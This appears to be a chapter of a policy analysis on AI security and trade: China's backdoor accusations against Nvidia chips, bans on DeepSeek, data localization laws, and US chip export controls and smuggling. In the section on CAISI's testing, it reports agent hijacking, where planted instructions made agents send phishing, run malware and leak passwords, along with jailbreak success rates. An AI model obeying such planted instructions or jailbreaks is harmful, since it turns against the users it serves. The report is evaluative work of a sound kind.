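In July 2025 China extended the same suspicion to AI hardware. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, had designed the H20 for China as a weaker version of its H100, and the US government had just reversed an effective ban on selling it there. Fortune (2025) reported that the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia on 31 July and demanded that it explain "backdoor safety risks" and provide supporting documents. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors.

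The regulator gave two grounds, according to TRT World (2025): American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and American AI experts had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Bill Foster, a member of the US Congress, had indeed proposed a law in May requiring Nvidia to build tracking into its chips to prevent smuggling to China (Trivium China, *CAC targets Nvidia's H20 chip over "backdoor" concerns*, 2025). But a proposal to add a function to future chips is not evidence that the H20 already had it, and the regulator did not publish a test of the chip. Even the Chinese experts who defended the summons spoke of what would happen if the risks were "validated" (Ma, *Zero tolerance for chips with security risks*, 2025).

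Nvidia therefore had to prove that it used no back doors. heise online's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* in effect described this as proving a negative. A chip of this kind has tens of billions of transistors and runs software that Nvidia updates, so an inspector could test it for months without being sure. Chinese chipmakers did not publicly face the same demand. The difference has a security reason, since the US government can give orders to Nvidia but not to Huawei. For the same reason, no amount of evidence from Nvidia would fully remove the concern.

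By 12 August, before reaching a verdict, the authorities had sent notices to a range of Chinese companies discouraging them from using the H20, most strongly for government and security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The stronger warning for government and security work made sense because a leak from a ministry does more damage than one from a video app.

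Later measures were less focused on the H20. In August officials were also telling data centres to buy at least half of their chips from Chinese manufacturers, according to PC Gamer's *Raising a digital digit to Nvidia*. By November new data centres with any state funding could use only Chinese AI chips, according to a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel orders for them.

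The November order covered AMD and Intel as well as Nvidia, although the summons had concerned a single Nvidia chip. The 30 per cent threshold is also hard to explain as a security measure. A back door would be just as dangerous in a data centre that was 40 per cent complete, but removing its chips would cost more. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, classes the order as "certainly harmful". That label refers to the order's effect on foreign suppliers' interests, not its effect on safety.

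In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200, on conditions set by his government. China then delayed the chips' import. In May 2026 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that the company had earned nothing from the H200 in China and did not know whether China would let any in. In July Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Applicants had to say how many they needed and why. The total might stay below 200,000, while a single data centre can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer chips.

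Officials had cited two worries about the H200: that American chips could threaten cybersecurity, and that a flood of them would hold back China's own chip industry. Their rationing fits the second worry better. Companies had to show that they needed the chips, but not that the chips were safe. By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, although the United States had cleared each to buy up to 100,000. Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland to support domestic chipmakers, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞) reported that regulators suggested Hong Kong, which has too few data centres to take many. Keeping the chips there instead of in Shenzhen would not make them any less vulnerable to a remote shutdown.

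A defender of the policy could answer that dependence is itself a security risk, since a country that buys only a few American chips and develops its own has less to lose if Washington stops supplies. The record of American export controls supports this argument. But the argument applies to any important foreign product, safe or not, and Nvidia could do nothing to address it. Analysts consulted for *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw the July decision as temporary relief for companies short of computing power, with self-sufficiency still the goal.

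Sales of the licensed chips to China may already have ended. In November 2026 Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had stopped shipping them after selling $2.4 billion worth in the quarter, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, Reuters reported.

### DeepSeek and the data it collects

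Other governments have treated Chinese AI with similar suspicion. In January 2025 a chatbot from the Hangzhou AI company DeepSeek became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek kept users' data on servers in China, where the law requires companies to help the state's intelligence services. Within days the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database, including users' chat histories, open to anyone online. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz warned the company. Governments therefore had public evidence of careless security and of where the data went, but not of Chinese officials reading it.

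Privacy regulators acted first. Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored them. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January 2025 the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The authority had applied the same law to ChatGPT in 2023, and its American developer, OpenAI, restored the service about a month later after improving its privacy information and age checks. Italy had no large chatbot of its own to protect in either case.

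A Chinese company can also get a restriction lifted by correcting the fault a regulator identified, as DeepSeek did in South Korea. DeepSeek withdrew its app from Korean app stores in February 2025 on the advice of the privacy regulator, which found that the company had sent users' data abroad without their consent. Some of what users typed had gone to a company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek stopped that transfer and revised its privacy policy, and the app returned in late April.

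Some bans cover only government devices. Taiwan, Australia and several American states barred DeepSeek from official devices or systems in early 2025. On 4 February, the Australian government ordered agencies to remove all DeepSeek products and web services, judging them an unacceptable security risk, but it did not publish its analysis. Tony Burke, the minister responsible, said the approach did not depend on a product's country of origin, but the order named one company and set no test that the company could pass. A government has more freedom over its own devices than over its citizens' phones, and official secrets justify more caution, but the government could have limited the ban to sensitive work.

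The Czech Republic matched its ban more closely to the risk. In July 2025 it barred DeepSeek's products from public administration after its cybersecurity agency warned that the Chinese state could access users' data. The agency exempted DeepSeek's open models, provided that outsiders could inspect them and users ran them locally without contacting the company's servers. Because DeepSeek publishes its model weights, ministries can run the models on their own computers without sending data to the company.

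### How CAISI tested Chinese models

A model can be untrustworthy even if the data it handles stays in the country. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, examined this problem by comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it built with universities and other agencies.

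One set of tests measured *agent hijacking*, in which an AI agent reading emails or web pages for its user follows instructions that an attacker has planted there. CAISI put agents in a simulated environment containing such instructions and counted how often they obeyed. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to do so than agents running on the leading American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away their users' passwords.

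CAISI also tried *jailbreaking*, which means wording a request to get round a model's refusals. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. In another test, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model, and one American model cost 35 per cent less on average for similar performance.

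CAISI published much better evidence about DeepSeek than China did about the H20. It tested actual products, reported numbers and ran the same tests on American models. The hijacking result should worry anyone who lets a DeepSeek agent read email, wherever the servers are. The jailbreaking result matters less for downloadable models, including gpt-oss, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. DeepSeek has since released newer models, which may do better or worse.

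The choice of tests was less neutral than the scoring. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told CAISI to study Chinese models, and in particular how closely they followed the Communist Party's line. CAISI did not test for other governments' propaganda, which models can also repeat. It did compare price and general ability, which matter to customers choosing between American and Chinese suppliers but have no bearing on security. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof of American dominance. His department, which oversees CAISI, also promotes American AI exports, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

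CAISI's report set no pass mark and banned nothing. A government could use such tests to write a fairer rule than a ban on one company. For example, it could bar any agent from handling official email if planted instructions hijacked it in more than a fixed share of trials. DeepSeek could then win approval by making its models harder to hijack, and an American model with the same weakness would fail. DeepSeek's app would still have to meet separate rules on where its users' data go.

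## Rules on where data must be kept

DeepSeek worried foreign regulators partly because it kept users' data in China, where the state could demand it. An obvious remedy is data localization, which means requiring companies to keep data in the users' own country. Governments had localization rules for banks, hospitals and telephone companies before chatbots existed. Some rules require only a local copy, which a foreign AI company can easily provide. Others forbid companies to send the data abroad, which may shut a foreign company out of the market.

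### From a spare copy to an export ban

Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez (2023), trade economists at the OECD, sorted these rules by strictness in *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures*. The table lists them from mildest to strictest.

| What the government requires | Example |
|---|---|
| Officials can get access, wherever the data are | Denmark's bookkeeping law since 2015 |
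| A copy stays in the country | Sweden's accounting law, which covers company accounts for seven years |
| Data stay in the country but may leave on stated conditions | Australia's health records law, which lets patients and their doctors see records from overseas |
| Data stay in the country unless officials approve a transfer | China's Cybersecurity Law, for operators of critical infrastructure |

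Many privacy laws, including the EU's, allow personal data to be transferred abroad only with safeguards. These laws do not require local storage, but they have the same effect as a localization rule when no safeguard is good enough.

Suppose a company trains its X-ray software in Toronto, and hospitals in another country send it their images. The software reads each image for the patient's doctor and, if the hospital agrees, the company adds the image to the training data for the next version. If the hospitals' government requires only a local copy, the company rents storage there and keeps using the images in Toronto. If the government allows transfers on conditions, the company might have to remove patients' names and sign a contract, but the images can still reach Toronto.

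If the images may not leave the hospitals' country, the company has to send its model weights there and run the software on rented local servers. If the smallest reliable installation costs €300,000 a year and can serve 10,000 customers, a foreign company with 500 customers would pay €600 per customer, while a local company with 10,000 would pay €30.

Training is a harder problem. The company could train the model on servers inside the country and bring back only the adjusted weights, but officials might ask whether the weights contain patients' data, since models can sometimes reproduce parts of what they were trained on. If the company decides this isn't worth the trouble, the next version of the model will learn nothing from those patients and may miss more disease in the people the rule was meant to protect.

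Some evidence suggests that data rules reduce how much AI increases trade. *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (OECD/WTO, 2025) describes research by Sun and Trefler, who found that adopting AI raised the number of foreign users tenfold, but that the effect was half as large in countries with strong restrictions on data flows. The index used to compare countries also covers other barriers to digital trade, so data rules may not explain the whole difference.

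### Which risks fall when data stay at home

Storing data in the home country brings them under its privacy law and lets its regulator inspect the servers. This helps if the data would otherwise go somewhere with weaker protection, but it does not make a company secure them. DeepSeek's unprotected database would have been just as exposed on a server in Italy. Local storage also does not stop foreign staff from logging in remotely. In May 2025 the Irish privacy regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mainly because staff in China could open Europeans' data and the company had not shown that the data were properly protected there.

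Governments also want their officials to be able to get data quickly. A bank supervisor investigating a fraud, for example, cannot wait months for a foreign court. A duty to provide access can meet this need without a storage rule, and Denmark replaced its storage rule with such a duty in 2015. Local storage also makes it easier for a government to read data it has no good reason to see, including the data of dissidents, who are usually in more danger from the police at home than from the police abroad.

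Keeping data from foreign police is harder. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, American authorities can order American companies to hand over data they control, wherever it is stored. A rule that data must stay in a country does not block such an order if an American company runs the server.

Localization can make spying harder, because a foreign state cannot easily give orders to a company that does no business in its territory. But hackers can break into a server from anywhere. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. *EU Cloud Certification at an Impasse*, by the German think tank cep, describes how localization can increase this risk. Companies have to protect more data centres with more staff, and may be unable to share information about attacks across borders.

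Data can also be lost if every copy is in one country. Ukraine used to bar government bodies from keeping their data in the public cloud. Its parliament changed the law a week before the Russian invasion of February 2022, and officials copied important records to servers abroad. Russia soon fired a missile at a government data centre.

### Five ways to control a transfer

China's main data laws require operators of critical infrastructure to keep personal and "important" data in the country and to pass a government security assessment before sending any abroad. Rules that took effect in September 2022 extended the assessment to other companies that export important data or large amounts of personal data. Opening a file on a Shanghai server from Toronto would count as exporting it.

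A company first assesses the risks itself and applies through the provincial regulator. The Cyberspace Administration then has 45 days to decide. According to Del Giovane and colleagues, officials consider how sensitive the data are, what the recipient has promised and whether the recipient's country protects data as well as Chinese law requires. Officials may also consider anything else they think necessary.

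In March 2024 the government relaxed the rules. A company now needs the assessment for personal data only if, in a year, it exports ordinary data on more than a million people or sensitive data on more than 10,000. It can also assume that it holds no "important data" unless officials have told it otherwise or published a list that includes its data. This partly addresses foreign firms' complaint that they could not tell what the term meant.

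The EU's privacy law lets most companies send data abroad without asking permission for each transfer. The European Commission can declare that a country protects personal data adequately, and companies can then send data there freely. For other countries, companies usually sign standard contract clauses that bind the recipient to European rules.

After Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems complained that Facebook was sending Europeans' data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could read them. His legal challenges led the EU's highest court to strike down the agreement that allowed such transfers, in 2015, and its replacement, in 2020. The court objected that American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans could not challenge it in court. Companies could still transfer data under contract clauses,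 but only after checking that the law in the recipient's country would let the recipient comply with them.

Companies could not correct that fault by contract, because their contracts do not bind spy agencies. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion for continuing the transfers under such clauses. By then the US government had issued an order limiting surveillance and creating a special court for complaints, and in July 2023 the Commission approved transfers again. The EU's General Court upheld this third arrangement in September 2025, but Philippe Latombe, the French politician who had challenged it, appealed.

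Critics call the judgments unfair because nobody checks French surveillance before data move from Germany to France. In 2020, however, the EU's court also limited how far France and other member states could make telecoms companies store everyone's records. Chinese companies face a higher barrier than American ones, since the Commission has made no adequacy decision for China. In June 2025 Berlin's privacy regulator reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal, because the company had not shown that data sent to China received protection equivalent to Europe's.

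In April 2018 India's central bank gave payment companies six months to start storing data on Indian payments only in India, so that it could supervise payments. Companies may process a payment abroad, but must delete the foreign copy within a day. In July 2021 the bank barred Mastercard from signing up new customers for not complying. The ban helped RuPay, India's own card network, but the bank lifted it in June 2022 once Mastercard had complied.

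Since September 2015, Russia has required companies to store Russians' personal data on servers in Russia, and in 2016 it blocked LinkedIn for failing to do so. The original law let companies send a copy abroad afterwards, so it did little to hide the data from foreign governments, but it made the data easier for Russian officials to reach.

The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, in force since April 2025, restricts who receives the data, but an American company can still store it in Germany. The rule names six countries, including China and Russia, and covers data such as health records on more than 10,000 Americans or genetic data on more than 100. American companies may not sell such data to buyers in those countries, or to foreign companies that those buyers mostly own. They may hire such a company as a supplier if they follow security requirements that keep it from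 accessing the data.

The rule applies to AI as well as to databases. In one of its examples, a developer may not simply license a chatbot to its Chinese parent company, because the chatbot was trained on Americans' health data and could reveal that data in its answers. Because the rule names specific countries, it addresses espionage better than a general localization law would, but it does nothing about hackers. American data brokers can also still sell the same records within the United States.

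### Counting the rules and modelling their cost

Del Giovane and colleagues counted close to 100 localization measures in 40 countries by early 2023, more than half of them introduced since 2015. More than two-thirds combined local storage with a ban on transfers, including nine in ten measures outside the OECD and a third of those inside it. Only 14 per cent of localization measures directly target personal data, according to the OECD and WTO, so privacy is probably not the main reason for most of them.

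These counts are rough because they treat a rule on company accounts and a rule on all banking data as one measure each, and they leave out privacy laws that block transfers without mentioning storage. A separate OECD count, *A Preliminary Mapping of Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Flow of Non-Personal Data* (López González, Del Giovane and Ferencz, 2025), found 124 measures on data that do not identify people, more than half of them likely to hinder trade.

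The OECD/WTO economists also estimated the cost of such rules, using past trade to work out how much exports fall as a country's score rises on an OECD index of barriers to digital services. Replacing general safeguards with case-by-case approval raises the score by 0.04 points. They estimate that an increase of that size adds about 12 per cent to the cost of exporting data and information services, but less than 2 per cent to the cost of exporting computer equipment.

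To estimate other effects, the economists surveyed businesses in 2022 and received 85 complete responses from 32 economies. On average, firms expected a rule requiring a local copy of data to raise their data management costs by 16 per cent, and a rule that also banned transfers to raise them by about 55 per cent. Firms also expected privacy safeguards to increase sales, because customers would trust them more. The economists then used these estimates in the WTO's model of the world economy to calculate how higher costs and greater trust would affect trade and output.

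| If governments everywhere… | World exports | World output |
|---|---|---|
| dropped their rules on data transfers | −2.1% | −0.9% |
| allowed transfers with safeguards | +3.6% | +1.8% |
| required case-by-case approval for transfers to a rival bloc | −1.8% | −0.9% |
| required case-by-case approval for all transfers abroad | −8.5% | −4.5% |
| dropped their localization rules | +0.3% | +0.2% |
| required only a local copy | +0.2% | almost 0 |
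| banned transfers in finance, telecoms and computer services | −1.0% | −0.6% |

In the model, requiring a local copy of data does little harm, partly because some countries would be replacing stricter rules with this one. Allowing transfers with safeguards raises output by 5 per cent in low-income economies and by 0.5 per cent in high-income ones.

The finding that safeguards are better than no rules depends heavily on the survey. Firms expected light safeguards to raise their data management costs by 9.5 per cent and their sales by 13.5 per cent, and the economists used the ratio of such answers to estimate the value of trust. About a third of firms said they did not know. If firms overestimated the extra sales, the economists might have found that dropping all the rules was better than having safeguards.

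The economists also assumed that case-by-case approval does not increase trust, so their model could not have shown that the benefits of such a system exceed its costs. The model puts no value on preventing an espionage operation or protecting a dissident. It also leaves out the possibility that a protected industry becomes efficient as it grows, which is the main economic argument for using localization to build up local firms. The OECD and WTO present the scenarios as hypothetical and warn against relying on exact figures. A finance ministry could use them to see that a ban on transfers costs far more than a requirement to keep a local copy, but not to decide whether a particular ban is worth its cost.

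### Who may own the cloud

European governments have argued for years over whether a secure cloud provider also has to be European. In 2019 the European Commission asked ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to design a certificate for cloud services. It would replace separate national schemes and let customers compare the security of different services. Certification would be voluntary, but EU law allows governments to make such certificates compulsory in sectors like energy and health.

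The first draft of the EU's cloud certification scheme (EUCS), in December 2020, only required providers to disclose where they kept data and which law applied. In May 2023 ENISA added a top level for the most sensitive services, modelled on France's SecNumCloud certificate. Providers at that level would have had to keep their global headquarters and all customer data in the EU, be free of control by non-EU companies, and refuse orders from foreign authorities. Some governments objected, and the March 2024 draft dropped the ownership rules, according to cep.

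Supporters argue that only European ownership puts a provider beyond the reach of foreign law. European companies would also benefit. Their share of the European cloud market fell from about 29 per cent in 2017 to about 15 per cent in 2022, according to the Commission, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold more than 60 per cent. Opponents reply that customers would lose access to some of the best-protected services and that other countries might retaliate.

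In January 2026 the European Commission tried to end the argument by proposing a law that would limit EU cybersecurity certificates to technical risks. Other laws would deal with sovereignty, and work on the cloud certificate would then resume, according to the Commission's *Cybersecurity package*. Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026) reported that the final draft was still pending that February.

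The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act brought back the ownership rules in June 2026. It would set four levels for cloud services sold to public bodies, and national governments would decide which level each sensitive service needs. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), a guide by the law firm Covington, describes the levels. Level 1 requires data and infrastructure to be in the EU. Level 2 also requires staff to be there, and a foreign-owned provider must prevent its home government from accessing the data. Level 3 requires European ownership and control, unless the Commission has recognised the owner's country. Level 4 removes that exception and also requires control over the software.

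Levels 2 and 4 also require a European cloud certificate, which does not exist yet. If the law took effect before the certificate was ready, no provider could reach either level.

The proposal was still before the European Parliament and national governments in November 2026. Several European groups support it, while critics, mostly foreign ones, call it discriminatory, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). European providers are open about their commercial interest. In *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy* (2026), the cloud providers' association CISPE welcomes the ownership levels and wants Europe to "back its own". Connect Europe (2026), which represents telecoms companies, asks for measures that create market opportunities for European providers.

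### Two rules against the four questions

China's security assessment and level 3 of the European proposal both aim to keep data from foreign governments, but they have different weaknesses. The Chinese rules define important data as anything that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health, which could cover almost any valuable data. Changes made in 2024 require officials to specify which data they mean. The European proposal addresses the narrower risk that a foreign government might order a provider to hand over data or stop its service. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to a Microsoft email account after American sanctions, although Microsoft said it had not cut off services to the court.

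China's rules formally treat domestic and foreign companies alike. Foreign companies need permission more often because their engineers and headquarters are abroad, but the risk also arises there. Level 3 of the proposal treats domestic and foreign companies less equally. A European provider with an American branch may also have to obey American orders, as the legal scholar Theodore Christakis points out in work that cep cites. The proposal requires such a provider to separate its foreign subsidiaries from the European parent, but the ownership test does not allow an American company to qualify by separating its European subsidiary.

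Milder measures would work for some data. China already accepts a standard contract for smaller exports of personal data, and could accept one for larger exports with official audits. European public bodies could encrypt their files and keep the keys, so that a provider under foreign orders could hand over only scrambled data. This works well for storage, but an AI service normally has to read data to answer questions about them, and encryption does not stop a provider from switching the service off. The case for an ownership rule is therefore stronger for an AI system that a hospital depends on every day than for the hospital's archives.

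A Chinese approval lifts the restriction for three years, but officials can also refuse for reasons the rules do not list, which a company cannot prepare for. An American company could not qualify for level 3 of the EU's proposed cloud sovereignty framework by improving its product. The Commission could recognise the United States only if American law could not force providers to disrupt their service. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the CLOUD Act made the stricter levels "difficult to reach", according to Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026).

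A recognised country must also keep its own market open to European cloud providers. That condition has no bearing on whether a foreign government can read a hospital's files, though it may be good trade policy. American companies could still sell their technology through a European-owned company, as Google does in France through S3NS, which the French defence firm Thales controls. China's wireless standard would have forced foreign manufacturers into a similar arrangement in 2004, but with far fewer partners to choose from. American companies would probably lose this option at level 4, because the provider would have to show that no foreign company controls the design of its software.

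## Security conditions in chip export licences

American officials worry that a rival's armed forces could use American chips against the United States. Since October 2022 the US government has therefore required a licence to ship the most powerful AI chips to China. The exporter applies for the licence, but most of the conditions concern what the buyer does afterwards.

### What an exporter has to check

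Suppose a data-centre operator in Johor, Malaysia, orders 1,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Nvidia first has to check whether the chip is on BIS's control list. The main measure for AI chips is *total processing performance* (TPP), which is the number of trillions of calculations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. The H200 does about 989 trillion calculations a second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. BIS lists data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some weaker ones. American rules cover the H200 even though it is made in Taiwan, because it depends on American technology.

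Nvidia then checks the destination. China is in BIS's Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, and exporting any listed chip there requires a licence. Malaysia is not in that group, and before November 2026 sales to ordinary Malaysian buyers did not need a licence in practice.

Nvidia also needs a licence if the Johor operator belongs to a Chinese group, even if the chips never leave Malaysia. It needs one to sell to anyone on the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of companies, universities and other bodies. Finally, some uses require a licence, such as military uses and, since November 2026, renting out computing power to Chinese companies on a large scale.

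Exporters cannot avoid the duty by not asking questions, because the export rules treat anyone who is aware that a forbidden use is highly probable as knowing about it. A wilful violation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

If Nvidia needs a licence, BIS decides on the application with other departments, including State and Defense. Under a *presumption of denial*, they normally refuse. Under *case-by-case review*, they weigh each application and can approve it with conditions, such as requiring the operator to screen its customers or report regularly on where the chips are.

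### Chips that fitted under the limit

The October 2022 rule aimed to keep advanced chips, the machines for making them, and supercomputers from China, according to *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, a law firm's summary. The rule covered chips that had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both limits, with a TPP of 4,992 and a speed of exactly 600. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, the same chip with its connections slowed to 400. Slower connections hinder training a model across thousands of chips, but the A800 was still a very good chip.

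In October 2023 BIS stopped using connection speed between chips as a test. It added a measure of computing power per square millimetre, to prevent chipmakers from selling a powerful chip as several smaller ones, and extended the licence requirement to Chinese-owned companies outside China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gave the purpose as restricting technologies that China could use to modernise its military. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368 was about half the main limit.

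Nvidia was complying with the export rules when it made weaker chips to stay within their limits. Safety standards for electrical plugs can be applied to each plug separately, but computing power adds up, so a buyer can link several weaker chips to do the work of a stronger one.

### The Diffusion Rule

By 2024 BIS was also concerned about chips being diverted through other countries. Under the pre-approval scheme for foreign data centres, which began that October, the host government had to assure the US government that the technology would be "safe and secure" (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration replaced this approach with a much larger scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide but relaxed the requirement for trusted buyers.

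The rule let eighteen partners, including Japan, Britain and Germany, buy chips almost freely, while China and other embargoed countries remained barred. All other countries, including India, Singapore and 17 of the EU's 27 members, got a quota. Most of these countries could each import chips with a total TPP of about 790 million up to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H200s. Small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer (about 1,700 H200s), did not count towards the quota. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes these as amounts of computing power too low to "present significant national security risks".

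A company that wanted more had to qualify as a trusted operator. According to the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website of US trade rules, BIS required companies outside the partner countries to have a credible plan for, or a record of, meeting physical, cyber and staff security standards, obeying American export law and respecting human rights. Neither the company nor its parents, subsidiaries or staff could have ties to the military and intelligence users that BIS restricts. The cybersecurity benchmark was FedRAMP High, which the US government uses for its most sensitive unclassified data in the cloud.

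Security conditions are well suited to reducing the risk of diversion. Guards and staff screening make chips harder to steal, and a company in Warsaw or Mumbai could qualify by improving its security.

BIS also limited where the trusted companies could build. A cloud company from the United States or a partner country had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in those countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside them. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with a million chips would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could have put at most 70,000 in Malaysia.

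The 7 per cent limit could reduce the damage if one country turned unfriendly. The requirement to keep half in the United States is harder to explain as a measure against smuggling, because a chip in Germany is hardly more likely to reach the Chinese army than one in Ohio. It makes sense if the aim is to keep the AI industry in America. The rule also put export controls on some model weights.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. It promised a replacement but did not publish one.

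The Diffusion Rule had rewritten some older requirements, including the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad, and exporters disagreed about whether these had lapsed with it. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that subsidiaries of Chinese technology companies in Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere bought advanced chips in the meantime. After an anonymous memo in Washington warned that "the floodgates have quietly opened", BIS announced on 31 May 2026 that the requirement had applied continuously since November 2023. Some officials privately disagreed. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026), a legal briefing, notes that the announcement did not require genuine data-centre operators to switch off chips they already had. The exporters who sold them may still be liable.

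### Deals with the Gulf and China

On the day BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule, President Trump began a tour of the Gulf. Nvidia announced a first delivery of 18,000 chips to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. The United Arab Emirates got American support for a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let Humain and the Emirati company G42 each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements, which the department called rigorous but did not specify.

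The security requirements may well be strict, but companies in other countries cannot copy them because, unlike the Diffusion Rule's conditions, they have not been published. The Emirati promise to finance American data centres does not affect where the chips in Abu Dhabi end up.

The government also began to set terms for sales to China itself. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that its H20 chip needed a licence, which stopped sales. It reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from licensed chips sold in China. Nvidia told investors that no regulation set out this arrangement. Few sales followed, partly because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. In December Trump offered to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 on similar terms, with the government's share at 25 per cent.

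The January 2026 rule for the H200 covers chips already on sale in the United States that have a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. BIS puts American customers first and requires the exporter to describe the buyer's physical security and list any Chinese company that will rent the chips. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must also verify that the buyer will not pass on model weights trained on them to undisclosed users. An independent laboratory must check a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states.

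These conditions apply only to chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese-owned company in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. ByteDance could therefore get H200s more easily for a data centre in Shenzhen than for one in Johor, even though American inspectors could visit Johor far more easily.

### How Chinese companies got the chips anyway

There is good evidence that chips have reached China illegally, but nobody knows how many. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) describes purchases by institutions that the US government had singled out for restrictions. A 2025 report for the Center for a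 New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, and may also have smuggled some into China. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) mentions allegations that $7.5 billion worth of chips went to Chinese firms, and *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals with Nvidia. Ang also reports that Indonesian officials raided a Megaspeed subsidiary at the FBI's request and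 found server racks without the chips, which suggests that nobody had ever installed them there.

The US Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, but its inquiry stopped after Nvidia's lawyer intervened, according to Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (2026). The department says it acted "strictly by the book", and the Justice Department reportedly took over the case. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections. No charges were public as of 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

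Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The estimate includes legal use, since renting chips abroad was mostly legal. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export law, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

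### The rule of November 2026

BIS narrowed that freedom with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November. It requires a licence when a data centre anywhere in the world rents companies from China or other embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s. The Johor operator could rent 700 of its 1,000 chips to a Chinese company without crossing the threshold, but not all of them.

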